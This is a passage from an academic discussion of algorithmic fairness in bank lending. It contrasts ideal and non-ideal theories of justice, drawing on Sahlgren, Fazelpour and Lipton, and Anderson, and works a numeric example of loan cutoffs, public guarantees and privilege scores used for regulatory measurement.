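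An ideal in which everyone does their duty gives little guidance on what to do when others fail in theirs. If employers underpay group 2, for example, it is not obvious what the bank owes that group's members. Fazelpour and Lipton raise the same problem for a protected trait that affects education, which then affects hiring. A causal model might measure the total effect, but it would not show how much responsibility belongs to schools and how much to the employer.

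Sahlgren reports three views of what people owe when someone else fails to do their share: they must do only their own share, they must also do the other person's, or the other person's failure cancels their duty. The first view requires the bank only to avoid adding discrimination of its own. The second also requires it to try to make up for employers' discrimination. The third would let the bank discriminate because employers do, which is hard to accept.

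Even a bank that accepts the second view does not have to make loans that harm people. The bank or a public body could provide other support alongside the decision. But a guarantee that protects only the lender encourages loans that hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose the bank earns 90 on a repaid loan and loses 110 on a default, which gives the break-even point of 0.55 used earlier. With a repayment chance of 0.4, its expected loss is 30. A public guarantee that pays the bank 50 for each default would cover that loss, but the borrower would still have an expected loss of 20.

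Protecting both sides would cost an average of 50 per loan, 30 for the bank and 20 for the borrower, and would leave the borrower no better off than without the loan. Giving the borrower 50 in cash would do more good. Support that raises the chance of repayment is more promising. If that chance rose to 0.6, the borrower would have an expected gain of 20 and the bank one of 10, so advice or a more flexible repayment schedule would be worth funding if it could achieve this for less than 30 per loan. Enforcing equal pay would address the cause and put the cost on the employers responsible.

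Liu and colleagues propose that a bank maximize the disadvantaged group's average improvement while limiting how much profit it gives up. The bank would in effect subsidize borrowers who would benefit from a loan but are not quite profitable, which in the loan example means people with a repayment chance between 0.5 and 0.55. The proposal avoids harmful loans, but an applicant whose chance is 0.4 because of low pay would get nothing from it.

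### Sahlgren on the non-ideal turn

Critics of ideal theory often call for a non-ideal approach without specifying what it would involve. Sahlgren distinguishes six versions, which a bank could apply as follows:

| Approach | What the bank would do |
|---|---|
| Reduce known wrongs | Stop staff from writing off late payments only in group 2 |
| Compare feasible options | Rank the lending rules it could actually adopt |
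| Plan a transition | Keep fair lending as a long-term goal and choose acceptable steps toward it |
| Study past injustice | Find out why the groups' repayment rates differ before using the file |
| Study what follows a prediction | Check how loan officers use the scores and how borrowers fare |
| Expect partial compliance | Choose a policy that works even if employers go on underpaying |

These approaches can be combined, and some still use ideals. A bank needs a goal to plan a transition and a standard to compare options, though comparing options doesn't require a complete picture of justice. Sahlgren concludes that theories are more or less ideal along several dimensions and that the more ideal methods remain useful alongside the others. Their simplifying assumptions help researchers study a value in isolation, without compromises. Someone who considers only what is feasible now may accept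 a series of compromises that never leads to a just society.

The table of wages and cutoffs illustrates both sides. The bank can choose between the two cutoffs at the unfair wage by comparing only the borrowers' gains, as Sen's argument would suggest. The better cutoff gives group 2 a gain of 40,000. The fair-wage row shows that the group would gain another 20,000 from lending if pay were equal. A bank that compared only the two cutoffs might miss this loss and conclude that nothing was wrong.

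### Measuring injustice without following the ideal

A bank can therefore base its decisions on applicants' chances of repaying at present wages and use the ideal world only for measurement. Privilege scores measure the gap between the predictions for a person in the real and ideal worlds, and a regulator could use that gap to decide where to investigate. Fazelpour and Lipton likewise accept that many fairness metrics are useful for diagnosis, but reject them as a definition of fairness.

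The ideal world can help researchers compare methods. But if pay is unjust, the method that predicts best in the ideal world may measure the injustice very well and still lead a bank to make harmful loans.

Measurement can influence decisions even when nobody intends it to. If a regulator ranked banks by how often their decisions matched those of the ideal world, a bank could rise in the ranking by lowering group 2's cutoff from 0.6 to 0.4, which would halve the borrowers' total gain. Companies can also use a good score to deflect criticism. Fazelpour and Lipton cite the hiring platform Pymetrics, which described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of demographic parity alone. A regulator would avoid some of this pressure by publishing the gap as a finding about wages and holding employers responsible for closing it.

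Anderson treats ideals as hypotheses, which suggests that the measurement could also be used to test them. In the bank's ideal world, members of group 2 earn fair wages and repay 60 percent of the time. If some employers raise these workers' pay to the fair level and their repayment rate rises only to 50 percent, the model has left something out, perhaps the debts they built up while underpaid. The bank would then have to lower its estimate of what fair pay alone can achieve, and the regulator would know that higher wages are only part of the remedy.
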